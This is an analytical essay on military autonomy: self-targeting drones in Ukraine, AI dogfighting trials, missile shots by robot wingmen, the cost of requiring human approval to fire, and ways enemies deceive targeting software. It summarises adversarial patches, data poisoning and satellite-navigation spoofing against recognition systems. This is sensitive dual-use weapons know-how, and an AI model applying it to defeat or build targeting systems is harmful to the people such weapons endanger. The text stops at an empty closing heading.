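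The technology's immaturity is also part of the explanation. Fedorov said Ukraine had not mass-produced the drone it tested in Crimea. In NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*, he describes autonomous attack as the next stage of the war. The Institute for the Study of War judged in June 2025 that drones with machine learning still needed people to adapt them to new surroundings. A year later, Beskrestnov said both sides were in the early stages of testing self-targeting in combat.

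Policy can't explain Russia's limited use of self-targeting drones in the same way. According to McAuliffe, Russian officials define human control as being able to alter or switch off a weapon, or to limit what it may attack. They do not insist that a person verify each target. If self-targeting drones were already much better than supervised ones, Russia would have little reason to limit their use. But it flew only dozens a day in 2025 and perhaps ten at a time over Zaporizhzhia in 2026, which suggests that the technology was unfinished, hard to produce or not much better than the alternatives.

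The sources don't show that weapons that choose their own targets perform badly. The miss in Zaporizhzhia and the attack on the market in Velykyi Burluk are consistent with poor performance, but they are single incidents, and people hear more about drones that kill civilians than about drones that hit lorries. Russia has extended the technology from the V2U to the Molniya, which suggests that it works, since an army would be unlikely to copy a system that had failed. Beskrestnov thinks that in this technology Russia has overtaken Ukraine, which has prototypes but has not scaled them up.

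Russia's decision to expand is only weak evidence that letting software choose the target wins fights. The same computer, which costs a few hundred dollars, also lets a Molniya navigate without satellites and fly in radio silence. Those abilities could justify the price even if a person picked every target before launch.

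## Does an AI that beats human pilots show that supervision loses?

AI has won clearer victories in air combat than in the drone war. In August 2020 it beat an American fighter pilot in all five of their simulated dogfights, and it has since flown real fighters against crewed ones. Software can evidently fly a fighter very well, but whether that has any bearing on human permission depends on what the AI and the people each controlled.

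### Five fights in a simulator

DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials to test whether an AI could learn close-range air combat. Eight teams entered. The winning AI, from a small company called Heron Systems, then fought a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, call sign Banger, who wore a virtual-reality headset. According to DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, the AI won with quick kills at the merge, the moment when two fighters flying towards each other meet. Banger survived the early passes only in the last fight. He never fired a shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*.

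The runner-up was an AI from Lockheed Martin. Its developers, Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, set out the rules:

- Each side flew a detailed model of an F-16, one against one, for up to five minutes. An aircraft that went below 1,000 feet lost.
- The only weapon was the gun. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a two-degree cone in front of its nose, and it did more damage at closer range.
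- The simulation gave the AI the opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, with no sensor error.
- The AI could adjust the stick, rudder and throttle 50 times a second. It had no trigger, because the simulation counted hits automatically.

Five wins out of five could be partly luck, since an AI with a true win rate of little more than half could also win five in a row. But Lockheed's AI also beat a graduate of the instructor course 5–0, which makes luck a poor explanation.

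The artificial conditions are a bigger concern. DeMay and colleagues call the perfect information unrealistic. DARPA's programme manager told The Next Web (*An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight*, 2020) that the AI might have been exploiting "some weird digital artifact" in the simulation. GTRI, a Georgia Tech institute that entered one of the losing AIs, points out that fighter pilots don't usually train in virtual reality.

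### From the simulator to real fighters

AI agents have flown two types of real fighter since then. None of the flights has produced a published win rate.

| Flights | What the AI controlled | What people aboard did | Published result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X-62A against a crewed F-16, from September 2023 | The flying | Two safety pilots could switch the AI off | No scores |
| Centaur on a Gripen E, May and June 2025 | The flying, and the signal to shoot | A pilot received the signal and could take over | No scores |
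| X-62A against a crewed T-38, April 2026 | The flying, using a live infrared sensor | A safety pilot could take over | 27 intercepts in eight flights |
| Saab's own AI on a Gripen E, announced November 2026 | The flying | Not stated | No scores |

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that DARPA used in its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. In its first AI flights, it fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons, and the results differed somewhat from those in the simulator, according to DARPA (2023). DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) announced the first flights against a human-piloted F-16. An officer told The Debrief that the test pilots began with defensive manoeuvres, went on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose passes. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers reprogrammed the aircraft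 overnight between flights.

*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, and that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. This is good evidence that the AI flew safely. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that anyone who sees only a dogfighting aircraft "misses the point", because dogfighting was a hard problem chosen for testing AI in the air. That purpose may explain why nobody published a score.

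Centaur, an AI from the German company Helsing, was tested in simulated long-range combat, where pilots fire missiles at aircraft they cannot see. The War Zone's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* reports that on the third flight, a Saab Gripen E running Centaur faced a crewed Gripen D, and Centaur told the pilot when to fire simulated missiles. Saab (2025) says that Centaur "cued the pilot to fire", while Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* says that it "issued fire commands". If Saab's wording is right, the pilot kept the decision to shoot.

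The 2026 flights of the X-62A partly answer the complaint about perfect information. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that test aircraft of this kind typically use simulated sensor data, but this time the AI worked from a noisy infrared picture of a real T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts, in which the AI flew the X-62A into a position to attack. It doesn't give the number of attempts, and the T-38 was a target, not an opponent in a scored duel. In parallel tests, the Air Force tested rules that stop an AI from breaking limits its users have set, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

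In November 2026, Saab announced that it had flown its own AI in long-range combat scenarios. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* doesn't name an opponent or say who decided to fire. Saab expects operational testing or use within months, according to Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems*.

### Why an AI wins close fights

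Reaction time partly explains the AI's win. A person takes about a quarter of a second to respond to something they see, and in that time the AlphaDogfight AIs could adjust their controls a dozen times. Heron's AI had also trained for far longer than a person could in a year. *AI Versus Ace* says it had flown 4 billion dogfights, equal to about 12 years of combat experience. Each dogfight would then have lasted a tenth of a second, so the 4 billion were probably individual control decisions.

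Aim mattered at least as much. At 1,000 feet, the gun's two-degree cone is about 35 feet across, roughly the wingspan of an F-16. A DARPA commentator credited Heron's AI with "superhuman aiming ability" in Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020). Exact data on the opponent must have helped, and a real gunsight would have to work with less exact data.

Software can also withstand acceleration that would impair a pilot. Hard turns can press fighter pilots into their seats with a force of up to nine times their weight, which tires them and can make them black out. This advantage can't explain the 5–0 result, because Banger was sitting in a simulator on the ground. The X-62A couldn't fully exploit it either, because two people were aboard. The advantage would matter most in an uncrewed fighter built to turn harder than a pilot could stand.

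Heron's AI flew straight at its opponents and shot first, which GTRI says fighter pilots don't typically do. The scoring encouraged this because a badly damaged winner counted the same as an undamaged one. In the final between the two best AIs, which Heron won 16–4, Lockheed's AI was usually destroyed in the first head-on exchange, and Heron's often finished with little health left. Pope and colleagues note that such attacks aren't feasible when self-preservation matters most. An air force that fought this way with crewed jets would lose many pilots even when it won, although it might accept the risk with cheap uncrewed aircraft.

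### Flying skill and permission to fire

Smithsonian magazine's *Human Interruption Slows Down Military Robots in Simulations* opens with the AlphaDogfight result, then describes SESU, the army simulations in which people kept interrupting robot swarms. AlphaDogfight compared an AI's flying with a person's, and neither side needed permission to shoot, so it isn't an example of humans getting in the way, although describing it alongside SESU makes it sound like one. The real flights that made any comparison also compared AI flying with human flying.

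In the earlier notation, a win like Heron's resembles S − R, the gain from automating steering and aiming. It gives no evidence about A − S, the gain from removing the person. Measuring A − S would require comparing two copies of the same AI, only one of which needed human approval to fire.

Frank Kendall, who predicted that a force with a human in the loop would lose, rode in the X-62A in May 2024 while its AI chased a crewed jet at over 550 miles per hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). The flight is good evidence that software can manoeuvre a fighter well, but it did not test his prediction.

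DARPA (2019) wanted the AI to take over "lower-order operations" so that pilots could concentrate on strategy, such as directing teams of uncrewed aircraft. An AI that wins turning fights is as useful under that plan as in a fully autonomous fighter.

### If a person approves the target before the merge

Suppose a person looks at the radar picture and approves an attack on one aircraft, and the approval lasts until the fight ends. If the two fighters are 10 miles apart and closing at 1,200 miles per hour, they will meet in 30 seconds. If the person takes 10 seconds to decide, 20 seconds remain, and the AI can keep flying towards the opponent in the meantime.

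The AI then keeps every advantage it had in AlphaDogfight. It reacts as fast, aims as well, can turn as hard and can attack head-on. A − S would be close to zero in a duel like that, because there is only one possible target and the person has already approved it. The Pentagon would class such an aircraft as semi-autonomous.

The person could also keep a veto during the fight without slowing the AI down, as the X-62A's safety pilots could switch off its AI. The veto might come too late to stop a particular burst of gunfire, but it could still end an attack that had gone wrong.

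Approval before the merge works less well in a fight between many aircraft. If eight fighters are turning in the same patch of sky, the software could confuse the approved target with a friendly aircraft, or a new enemy could appear behind the AI's aircraft. If a human instead pre-authorised attacks on any clearly hostile aircraft nearby, the AI would choose among them, so its ability to tell friend from enemy would matter much more than in a duel.

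### If the AI has to ask during the fight

A rule requiring fresh permission for every shot would be very different. Take a head-on pass at 1,200 miles per hour, or 1,760 feet per second. Under the AlphaDogfight rules, the opponent is in gun range from 3,000 down to 500 feet, which lasts only about 1.4 seconds. Suppose that the AI keeps its nose on the opponent throughout and asks for permission when the opponent comes into range. Damage per second rises steadily as the distance shrinks, so a delay of t seconds leaves

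share of damage = 1 − (t / 1.42)²

| Delay before the AI may fire | Share of the damage it can still do |
| --- | --- |
| 0.25 seconds | 97% |
| 0.5 seconds | 88% |
| 1 second | 50% |
| 1.42 seconds or more | None |

A quarter-second delay for human approval would barely reduce the AI's advantage, but it is only long enough for a person to press a button when a light flashes. Americans for Responsible Innovation allows three seconds for minimal awareness, which is twice as long as the whole head-on pass. Requiring a person to approve each shot would therefore either eliminate the AI's advantage in head-on attacks or leave the person too little time to catch a mistake.

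The AI would have more time to ask for permission to fire when it was behind an opponent. In one of Lockheed's simulated fights, the AI overshot, came round again and kept getting shots for about four seconds. Waiting one second for permission would use up roughly a quarter of that time. The AI would also keep its skill at getting behind opponents and avoiding their guns, since neither needs permission. But many chances to shoot are much shorter. Pope and colleagues found that training fights often ended soon after the first chance to shoot, sometimes within a single step of the simulation, which would be a fiftieth of a second.

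The AI could ask for approval to fire a few seconds before it expected to have a shot, but a turning opponent makes that moment hard to predict. Asking again would also add little protection in a duel, because the person would be approving an attack on the same aircraft they had approved before the merge.

### Long-range fights

Close gun fights put human decisions at the greatest disadvantage, but they may not be the most important kind of air combat. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights and that the next step is combat beyond visual range. If two fighters 50 km apart fly towards each other at 300 metres per second each, they get 600 metres closer every second. A pilot who takes two seconds to act on an AI's signal fires when the opponent is 1.2 km nearer, about 2 per cent of the starting distance.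 The delay could still matter if both sides were ready to fire at the same moment, because the first missile may force the other aircraft to turn away.

The Gripen flights come closest to testing the effect of requiring a pilot's permission to fire, because the AI did the flying and, in Saab's account, signalled to a pilot who fired. Saab could repeat the same scenarios with the simulated missile launching automatically on the AI's signal. It would need to record how long pilots took to respond, which signals they refused, and whether they were right to refuse. If pilots nearly always fired within a second or two and the outcomes barely changed, A − S would be small in this kind of fight.

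## What have trials of crewed fighters with robot wingmen shown?

In the Gripen flights, the pilot who received the signal to shoot sat in the aircraft the AI was flying. A loyal wingman, by contrast, is an uncrewed combat aircraft that flies with a crewed one and takes tasks from it, so the person who approves its shots is not on board. The US Air Force calls its version a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, or CCA. Between late 2025 and the end of 2026, Turkey, Australia and the United States all fired air-to-air missiles from loyal wingmen.

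### Who does what

A pilot gives a robot wingman tasks rather than steering it, and the wingman's software works out how to fly them. According to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025), an F-22 pilot used a tablet in October 2025 to command an MQ-20 Avenger, an older drone that often stands in for a CCA. GA-ASI, the General Atomics aircraft division that makes the MQ-20, says that in a demonstration with the same two types of aircraft, the F-22's pilot could tell the drone to manoeuvre, change its route, patrol an area or engage an airborne threat.

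A year later, an F-22 pilot directed a real CCA, Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the pilot gave high-level orders, which the Fury's software interpreted and carried out as manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

Weapons are subject to a stricter rule. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* says that these aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release one. This rule belongs to the CCA programme, though some news reports present it as a general American ban on autonomous firing. Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons after review, so the Air Force could presumably change the rule without changing the aircraft.

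In the same announcement, General Dale White, who manages the programme, says the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if a person orders an attack on a particular target and the software then handles the missile's release. But White's words could also describe a system in which a person authorises attacks in advance and the aircraft chooses the targets. In all the tests so far where the accounts describe the decision, a person ordered the particular attack.

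### One missile shot over Woomera

The most complete public account of a wingman's shot comes from Australia. The aircraft was an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed for the Royal Australian Air Force. It worked with a two-seat Super Hornet fighter and an E-7A Wedgetail, a converted airliner that carries a large radar and a crew of operators to direct other aircraft. TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* dates the shot to 8 December 2025. According to Boeing (2025), it went like this:

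1. The three aircraft took off from separate places.
2. Once they were airborne, an operator aboard the Wedgetail took charge of the Ghost Bat, to keep it safe and oversee the attack.
3. The Super Hornet joined the Ghost Bat in formation. It identified and tracked the target, a jet-powered drone.
4. The three aircraft shared the targeting data.
5. The Ghost Bat adjusted its position and received authorisation from the Wedgetail.
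6. It fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided missile for attacking aircraft beyond visual range, and destroyed the drone.

Boeing calls this an "autonomous weapon engagement", but also says that the Super Hornet found the target and someone on the Wedgetail permitted the attack. The software flew the Ghost Bat into position and carried out the launch. It did not have to find or recognise the target, so it had less to do than a supervised autonomous weapon would.

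Boeing doesn't say how long the authorisation took. As in the Gripen's long-range fights, a delay of a few seconds would usually matter little, and the operator can decide while the wingman moves into position.

The number of radio links could matter more than the delay. For this shot to go ahead, the Super Hornet had to send data to the Ghost Bat and the Wedgetail, and the Wedgetail had to send its approval to the Ghost Bat. As a simplified, invented example, suppose these are three separate links, and each has the same probability of working at the critical moment, independently of the others. The chance that the shot can go ahead is then that probability cubed.

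| Arrangement | Links needed | If each works 95% of the time | If each works 70% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Super Hornet tracks, Wedgetail approves | 3 | 86% | 34% |
| Super Hornet tracks and approves | 1 | 95% | 70% |
| Super Hornet tracks, nobody approves | 1 | 95% | 70% |
| Wingman tracks with its own sensors, nobody approves | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Removing the person from the Woomera arrangement would have raised the chance from 86 to 95 per cent. Moving the approval to the Super Hornet, which already had the target on its screen, would have raised it by the same amount. As long as a wingman depends on a crewed aircraft for its target, approval from that aircraft adds no link. Full autonomy offers a further advantage only when the wingman can find and identify the target alone. Real networks can route messages around a broken link, so the penalty for needing three links would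 usually be smaller than the one calculated here, and permission given before contact would remove it.

### The other shots

| Aircraft | Date | Weapon and target | Who approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kizilelma, Turkey | Late 2025 | Two Gökdoğan missiles, one at a real target drone | Unclear |
| MQ-28, Australia | 8 December 2025 | AIM-120, destroyed a real target drone | Operator on the Wedgetail |
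| YFQ-44A, United States | July 2026 | Inert AIM-120 at a digital target | An operator, reportedly on the ground |
| YFQ-42A, United States | November 2026 | AIM-120 at a digital target | Not named, but programme rules require a person |
| MQ-28, in California | Announced December 2026 | Small guided bomb at a ground target | Operator at a ground station |

Sources give two dates for the first American shot. La Nouvelle Tribune's *US Air Force : le drone Fury d'Anduril tire pour la première fois* (2026) gives 15 July, the day of the announcement, but the caption of an Air Force photograph, Healy's *Test phase* (2026), points to 10 July. According to Anduril, quoted in Trevithick's *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (2026), the company's software received a target track, an operator told the aircraft to engage, and it fired.

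New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026) says that operator was on the ground. It also says the aircraft sought out the target by itself, which is more than Anduril's statement claims. The target was digital, meaning it existed only as data that some computer had to supply. *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the missile was inert. The test was good evidence that the Fury could receive an order and launch a missile safely, but it could not show whether the aircraft would find or hit an enemy fighter.

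General Atomics' rival aircraft, the YFQ-42A Vengeance, followed with its own live-fire test in November. It fired its missile from an internal bay, which the company says helps with stealth, while the Fury carried its missile under a wing. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that this target was also digital. A Vengeance crashed in the Californian desert that year, and La Nouvelle Tribune reports that flight tests stopped for a month.

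Turkey's Kizilelma probably fired first. Trevithick dates its shots to December 2025, and La Nouvelle Tribune dates them to the end of November. Neither reports who approved them, so the test can't be counted as evidence for or against human supervision.

Scanlon (2026) reports in *Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat drops its first bomb in strike test* that the Ghost Bat dropped its first bomb less than a year after its missile shot. It took off and moved into position by itself while trying to stay hidden from simulated threats. An operator at a ground station then authorised the strike. Boeing did not say whether the bomb hit, according to UA.News' *Boeing Ghost Bat drops bomb in US for first time*.

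These trials don't establish a hit rate. The Ghost Bat's single missile destroyed its target, but one hit from one shot is compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 3 to 100 per cent. Wing Commander Phillip Parsons, quoted by the Australian Department of Defence (2025), said the team took nine months to get from idea to execution. Nobody reports that the target shot back.

As the approval column shows, whenever the accounts identify who permitted the shot, that person was aboard a Wedgetail or on the ground, never in a fighter. The F-22 pilots who directed wingmen gave them only practice tasks. The trials therefore tested directing a wingman from a fighter separately from approving a shot, although these programmes are usually illustrated by a fighter pilot in combat ordering a robot to shoot.

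### How many wingmen can one pilot manage?

The F-22 pilots each directed one aircraft. One operator aboard a Wedgetail directed the most in these trials, during a June 2025 mission against an airborne target. Janes reports that the operator took control of two Ghost Bats in flight, and Boeing (2025) reports a third that existed only in software. The Ghost Bats practised flying ahead of crewed aircraft to protect them.

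Three aircraft is far fewer than the hundred vehicles in DARPA's swarm trial, but the commander in that trial directed groups, not individual attacks. A Wedgetail operator's result also does not apply to a fighter pilot, because the operator works at a desk while someone else flies the plane.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much it matters which seat the wingmen are controlled from. Suppose a fighter pilot spends 40 seconds of each minute flying and watching for threats. Checking each wingman's position and perhaps giving it a new order takes 6 seconds a minute, and approving a shot takes another 10 seconds.

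| In one minute | Fighter pilot | Wedgetail operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own aircraft | 40 s | 0 s |
| Directing three wingmen | 18 s | 18 s |
| Total with no shots to approve | 58 s | 18 s |
| Total with three shots to approve | 88 s | 48 s |

The pilot can only just manage three wingmen on patrol, and falls behind if even one needs approval to fire. If an enemy missile is coming and the pilot's own aircraft takes all 60 seconds, the pilot has no time for any wingman. The Wedgetail operator can direct all three and approve three shots with 12 seconds to spare.

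This conflicts with the earlier calculation about radio links, because the pilot tracking the target has the most reliable connection to the wingman but the least time, while the operator on the Wedgetail has time but depends on more links. An air force could let either of them approve targets, depending on who is free and in contact. It could also have the pilot approve targets before the fight starts, when the pilot has attention to spare. Both options would preserve more human control than letting the wingman decide, and both could be tested in a simulator.

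Pilots will also spend more attention on a wingman they don't trust to keep its distance. In *Loyal Wingman Assessment*, Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2024) propose a way to study this with Brazilian military simulation software. They would score a wingman's "naturalness" by its speed, acceleration and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), and its "comfort" by how close it comes to the pilot and how often a collision looks possible. They would initially count anything within half a nautical mile as too close. Military pilots would then fly defensive patrols beside the wingman and answer questionnaires, and the researchers would check whether the scores matched their answers.

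That is a plan rather than a result, and comfort is only part of workload. A pilot may feel comfortable beside a wingman and still miss a warning light while giving it orders. A study of how pilots approve a wingman's requests would need to count such misses, time each decision, and record how often pilots approved a friendly aircraft as a target by mistake. It should report results separately for the minutes when the pilot is also under attack, since an average over the whole flight would hide them.

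### Does a team beat crewed fighters alone?

The Air Force gave production contracts to both Anduril and General Atomics in June 2026, four months early according to AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*. It planned to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. By October it was aiming for 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032. Australia put about A$1.4 billion into its programme on the day it announced the missile shot, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat* (2025).

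These are large commitments, but they are weak evidence about combat. The American contracts came before either aircraft had fired a missile. According to Trevithick, the Air Force wants wingmen to add numbers, extend what crewed fighters can detect and reduce the risk to pilots. Wingmen may well do all three, and one that waits for permission to shoot could do so too.

Exercises with crewed aircraft have mostly dealt with more basic matters, such as deployment and maintenance. In June 2026 the Ghost Bat flew alongside F-35s, F-15s and radar aircraft in Valiant Shield, a large exercise in the Pacific. Boeing said it gained information on deploying and maintaining the aircraft, according to AVweb's *Boeing MQ-28 Flies With U.S. Air Force In Indo-Pacific Exercise* (2026). At Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, the Fury flew several sorties and joined simulated scenarios with crewed aircraft, while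 ground crews practised refuelling it, loading inert missiles and relaunching it. Operational testers collected data there, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026). Neither article compares the results of fighters with wingmen to those of the same fighters without them.

Such a score would be easy to misread anyway. If eight fighters do better once eight wingmen join them, the obvious explanation is that they have twice as many aircraft. A fair comparison would hold cost equal. Suppose a crewed fighter costs $100 million and carries six missiles, and a wingman costs $25 million and carries two, one under each wing. These figures are invented, except that the Fury does have two places to hang weapons.

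| Force | Cost | Missiles | Pilots at risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 fighters | $800 million | 48 | 8 |
| 8 fighters and 8 wingmen | $1 billion | 64 | 8 |
| 6 fighters and 8 wingmen | $800 million | 52 | 6 |

Adding wingmen to the eight fighters gives a third more missiles, but a mixed force of six fighters and eight wingmen, which costs the same as the eight fighters alone, carries only 8 per cent more. If the wingman's price rose above about $33 million, the crewed fighters would carry more missiles per dollar. Even then, the mixed force would spread its missiles over 14 aircraft instead of eight, and a commander could send the uncrewed ones ahead to draw fire. But it would have two fewer pilots to exercise judgement, and the remaining six would have more to do.

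I expect crewed fighters with robot wingmen to win many equal-cost comparisons if the wingmen stay cheap. The trials have not shown this, because their published results include no equal-cost comparison and no test against an opposing force.

### Hudson's objection to teaming

Bryan Clark, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, doubts that crewed and uncrewed units should work so closely. After Hudson ran wargames for the US Navy, Clark said that teaming concepts "suboptimise both the manned and unmanned components of the team", Fabey reports in *Analysis indicates US Navy should shift from teaming manned and unmanned force*. He wanted the navy to develop more operations that use only uncrewed systems.

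Clark's main example is stealth. A submarine or an F-35 stays hidden beside a robot only if the robot is equally hard to detect. But stealthy robots with enough range are expensive and complex, so the navy can afford fewer of them and will be less willing to lose them. Clark accepted that an uncrewed ship could usefully carry extra missiles for a carrier group. His remarks explain why teaming might do harm, but without knowing the forces and losses in the games, we cannot tell how much harm it did.

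Clark (2023) had made a similar case to a congressional subcommittee, using the Air Force's wingman as an example. A wingman that has to match a fighter's speed, endurance and defences loses much of its price advantage. It also uses the fighter's standard formations and procedures, which Chinese planners study for weaknesses. Clark suggested giving the aircraft simpler work, such as jamming enemy radars from close by, rather than having it evade threats and deliver weapons.

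The stealth argument is weaker when the two aircraft fly far apart, as they would if the wingman went well ahead of its fighter. The price argument is harder to dismiss, because in the example above the mixed force loses its advantage in missiles if the wingman costs a third more.

Patt and Clark argue in *Unalone and Unafraid* that cheap uncrewed systems can do without strong defences of their own, but must therefore work with other uncrewed systems and with crewed platforms. They oppose treating the robot as an attachment to one crewed ship or aircraft.

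All of this concerns which machines operate together, not who decides to fire. An officer on shore can still authorize fire from a group of uncrewed ships with no crewed vessel nearby, and a wingman flying beside an F-22 could, under different rules, fire without the pilot's permission. Clark and Patt also co-wrote the CSBA study of "mosaic" forces described earlier, in which the side with many uncrewed units did well while human commanders approved its plans.

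Clark goes further in one sentence of the 2023 testimony, saying that in most missions "increasing operator involvement is more likely to reduce performance than to improve it". He is discussing people who relay information between machines that could exchange it directly. Approving a shot is a different job, but it is also a form of involvement, and he may expect it to reduce performance too. He cites no trial or game result to support the claim.

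His own analogy seems to leave room for human judgement. In the warehouse he uses as a model, simple robots carry the shelves, and people recognise and pick up the items because those tasks are hard for machines. A military version might have people recognise targets for as long as they do it better than machines.

Following his advice could still make supervision harder. A fighter pilot near a wingman can reach it over a short link, while an officer far from an all-uncrewed group needs a long one that is more exposed to jamming. The officer would then have to give the group permission in advance more often.

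### A test against unsupervised wingmen

None of these trials compared a supervised wingman with the same aircraft firing without supervision, so they give no value for A − S. They do show that the equipment to measure it exists. The Fury and the Vengeance have both attacked digital targets, and testers using such targets don't need to launch a missile, only to record when the aircraft would have fired.

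The same wingman could fly the same scenarios under three rules: a fighter pilot approves each shot, gives permission before contact, or leaves every shot to the software. The pilot would have to fly and fight in all three, because much of the disadvantage of approving shots probably comes from the attention it takes. Some of the simulated aircraft should be friendly or civilian, because a trial with only enemy targets would favor full autonomy by not testing whether the software shoots the wrong aircraft.

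If requiring human approval cut the share of successful attacks from 90 to 80 per cent, a trial with about 200 attempts with approval and 200 without would usually detect the drop. With ten digital targets in each flight, that would take about 20 flights with approval and 20 without, or fewer if much of the testing moved to a simulator.

Both American aircraft were due to take part in Emerald Flag, an Air Force exercise in December 2026. An Air Force spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the service would "provide limited details" afterwards and would not discuss its test plans or the outcomes it wanted.

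## How easily can an enemy deceive an autonomous weapon?

The target drones and digital aircraft in the wingman trials were not disguised. An army at war hides its real equipment and sets out decoys for the enemy to hit. Opponents of autonomous weapons expect such tricks to defeat these weapons, but people fall for decoys too, so deception favours human supervision only if a person would have seen through it.

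### How recognition software goes wrong

Developers train an attack drone's recognition software on labelled pictures. The software scores how closely each object in a new picture matches the types it was trained on, such as tank or lorry, and treats anything above a set score as a possible target. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst quoted by UNN, says the software compares camera images with stored examples and does not "understand" the situation as an operator does.

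Decoys are built to score highly as targets and camouflage lowers the score of real ones, so an inflatable tank in an open field may score higher than a real tank under branches. Changing the threshold for attack doesn't solve this. Raising it makes the drone ignore more real tanks as well as more decoys, and lowering it makes the drone attack more of both.

Fog, rain, snow and darkness weaken ordinary and infrared cameras. Dense cities often confuse even sophisticated software and well-trained operators, according to CSIS.

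Software also fails on scenes unlike those it was trained on. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of a model trained on overhead pictures of Houston, which would do badly in Germany or Russia because the landscape is different. The model's confidence score may stay high even when its answer is wrong.

An enemy can also design a pattern to mislead the software. Trend's *Terminátor sa pozerá. Je nutné začať s vývojom protiopatrení voči AI*, a Slovak commentary from 2025, explains that stickers or paint can make software misread a vehicle or fail to separate it from the background. Captured drones are valuable because a designer with a copy of the software can test patterns on it until one works, instead of guessing. The code in the AI-equipped Russian Molniya was unencrypted, whereas CSIS says Ukrainian developers encrypt theirs.

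Data poisoning means planting false examples in training data, and Americans for Responsible Innovation also lists it as a threat. Ukrainian companies collect some of their training data from social media, where an enemy could post mislabelled pictures, but the sources contain no reported case of this.

An enemy can also spoof a drone's position by imitating the signals of navigation satellites, so that the drone's receiver calculates a false location. This is a particular problem for a fully autonomous weapon, because it is authorised in advance to attack only within a stated area. A spoofed drone could attack outside that area while its navigation system places it inside. Visual navigation gives the drone an independent check on its location.

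### Tests on real objects

A change of view can badly impair recognition from the air, as a US Air Force test reported by Defense One in 2021 showed. An experimental program had learned to find a single missile seen at an angle. When given data from a different sensor that looked almost straight down at several missiles, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but estimated its accuracy at 90 per cent. Nobody had tried to deceive the program, and the test used sensor data without a weapon, so it measured only recognition.

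*Four Battlegrounds* (Scharre, 2023) describes a physical trial in which DARPA engineers spent six days training a camera system to detect Marines walking. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the system undetected. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. All eight succeeded. A human guard would have noticed a cardboard box crossing a field, but the system had learned to recognize only people walking.

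Patterns designed to fool image-recognition software have also worked on physical objects. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The software misread the sign in every laboratory picture and in 84.8 per cent of video frames filmed from a moving car. Du, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested a view closer to a drone's. They placed printed patterns on or beside real cars and photographed them from above. The patterns made detection significantly worse.

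In much other research on such patterns, researchers only edit the pattern into an image file. Success in these digital tests is weaker evidence about combat, because a real pattern also has to work through mud, shadow and a blurred camera, and from any direction the drone approaches. Trend says camouflage of this kind can cut recognition to less than one per cent, but names no study, so it is unclear whether the figure comes from digital or physical tests.

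Trend also points out that a pattern made to defeat software can be easy for people to notice. A lorry covered in bright blotches might escape a fully autonomous drone but catch the attention of the first operator who sees it. This is the best case for supervision, because the person and the software make different mistakes.

All these tests predate 2025, and recognition software has improved a great deal since. Cheap drones benefit only partly, because their small computers cannot run the largest models. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) that his drones' AI is "very different" from the kind that runs in data centres or drives a Tesla. According to CSIS, Ukrainian engineers train small models on small sets of pictures, which lets them retrain quickly when the enemy changes its camouflage.

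How quickly developers can teach software to recognise a new target depends on how soon they can collect examples. CSIS describes Zvook, a Ukrainian network that recognises drones and missiles by their sound. When a new type appears, the team needs about a week to record enough of its sound. Zvook's false-positive rate is 1.6 per cent, so software can be quite reliable on a battlefield. However, an engine's noise is harder to disguise than a lorry's outline.

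### Mannequins, stripes and inflatable jets

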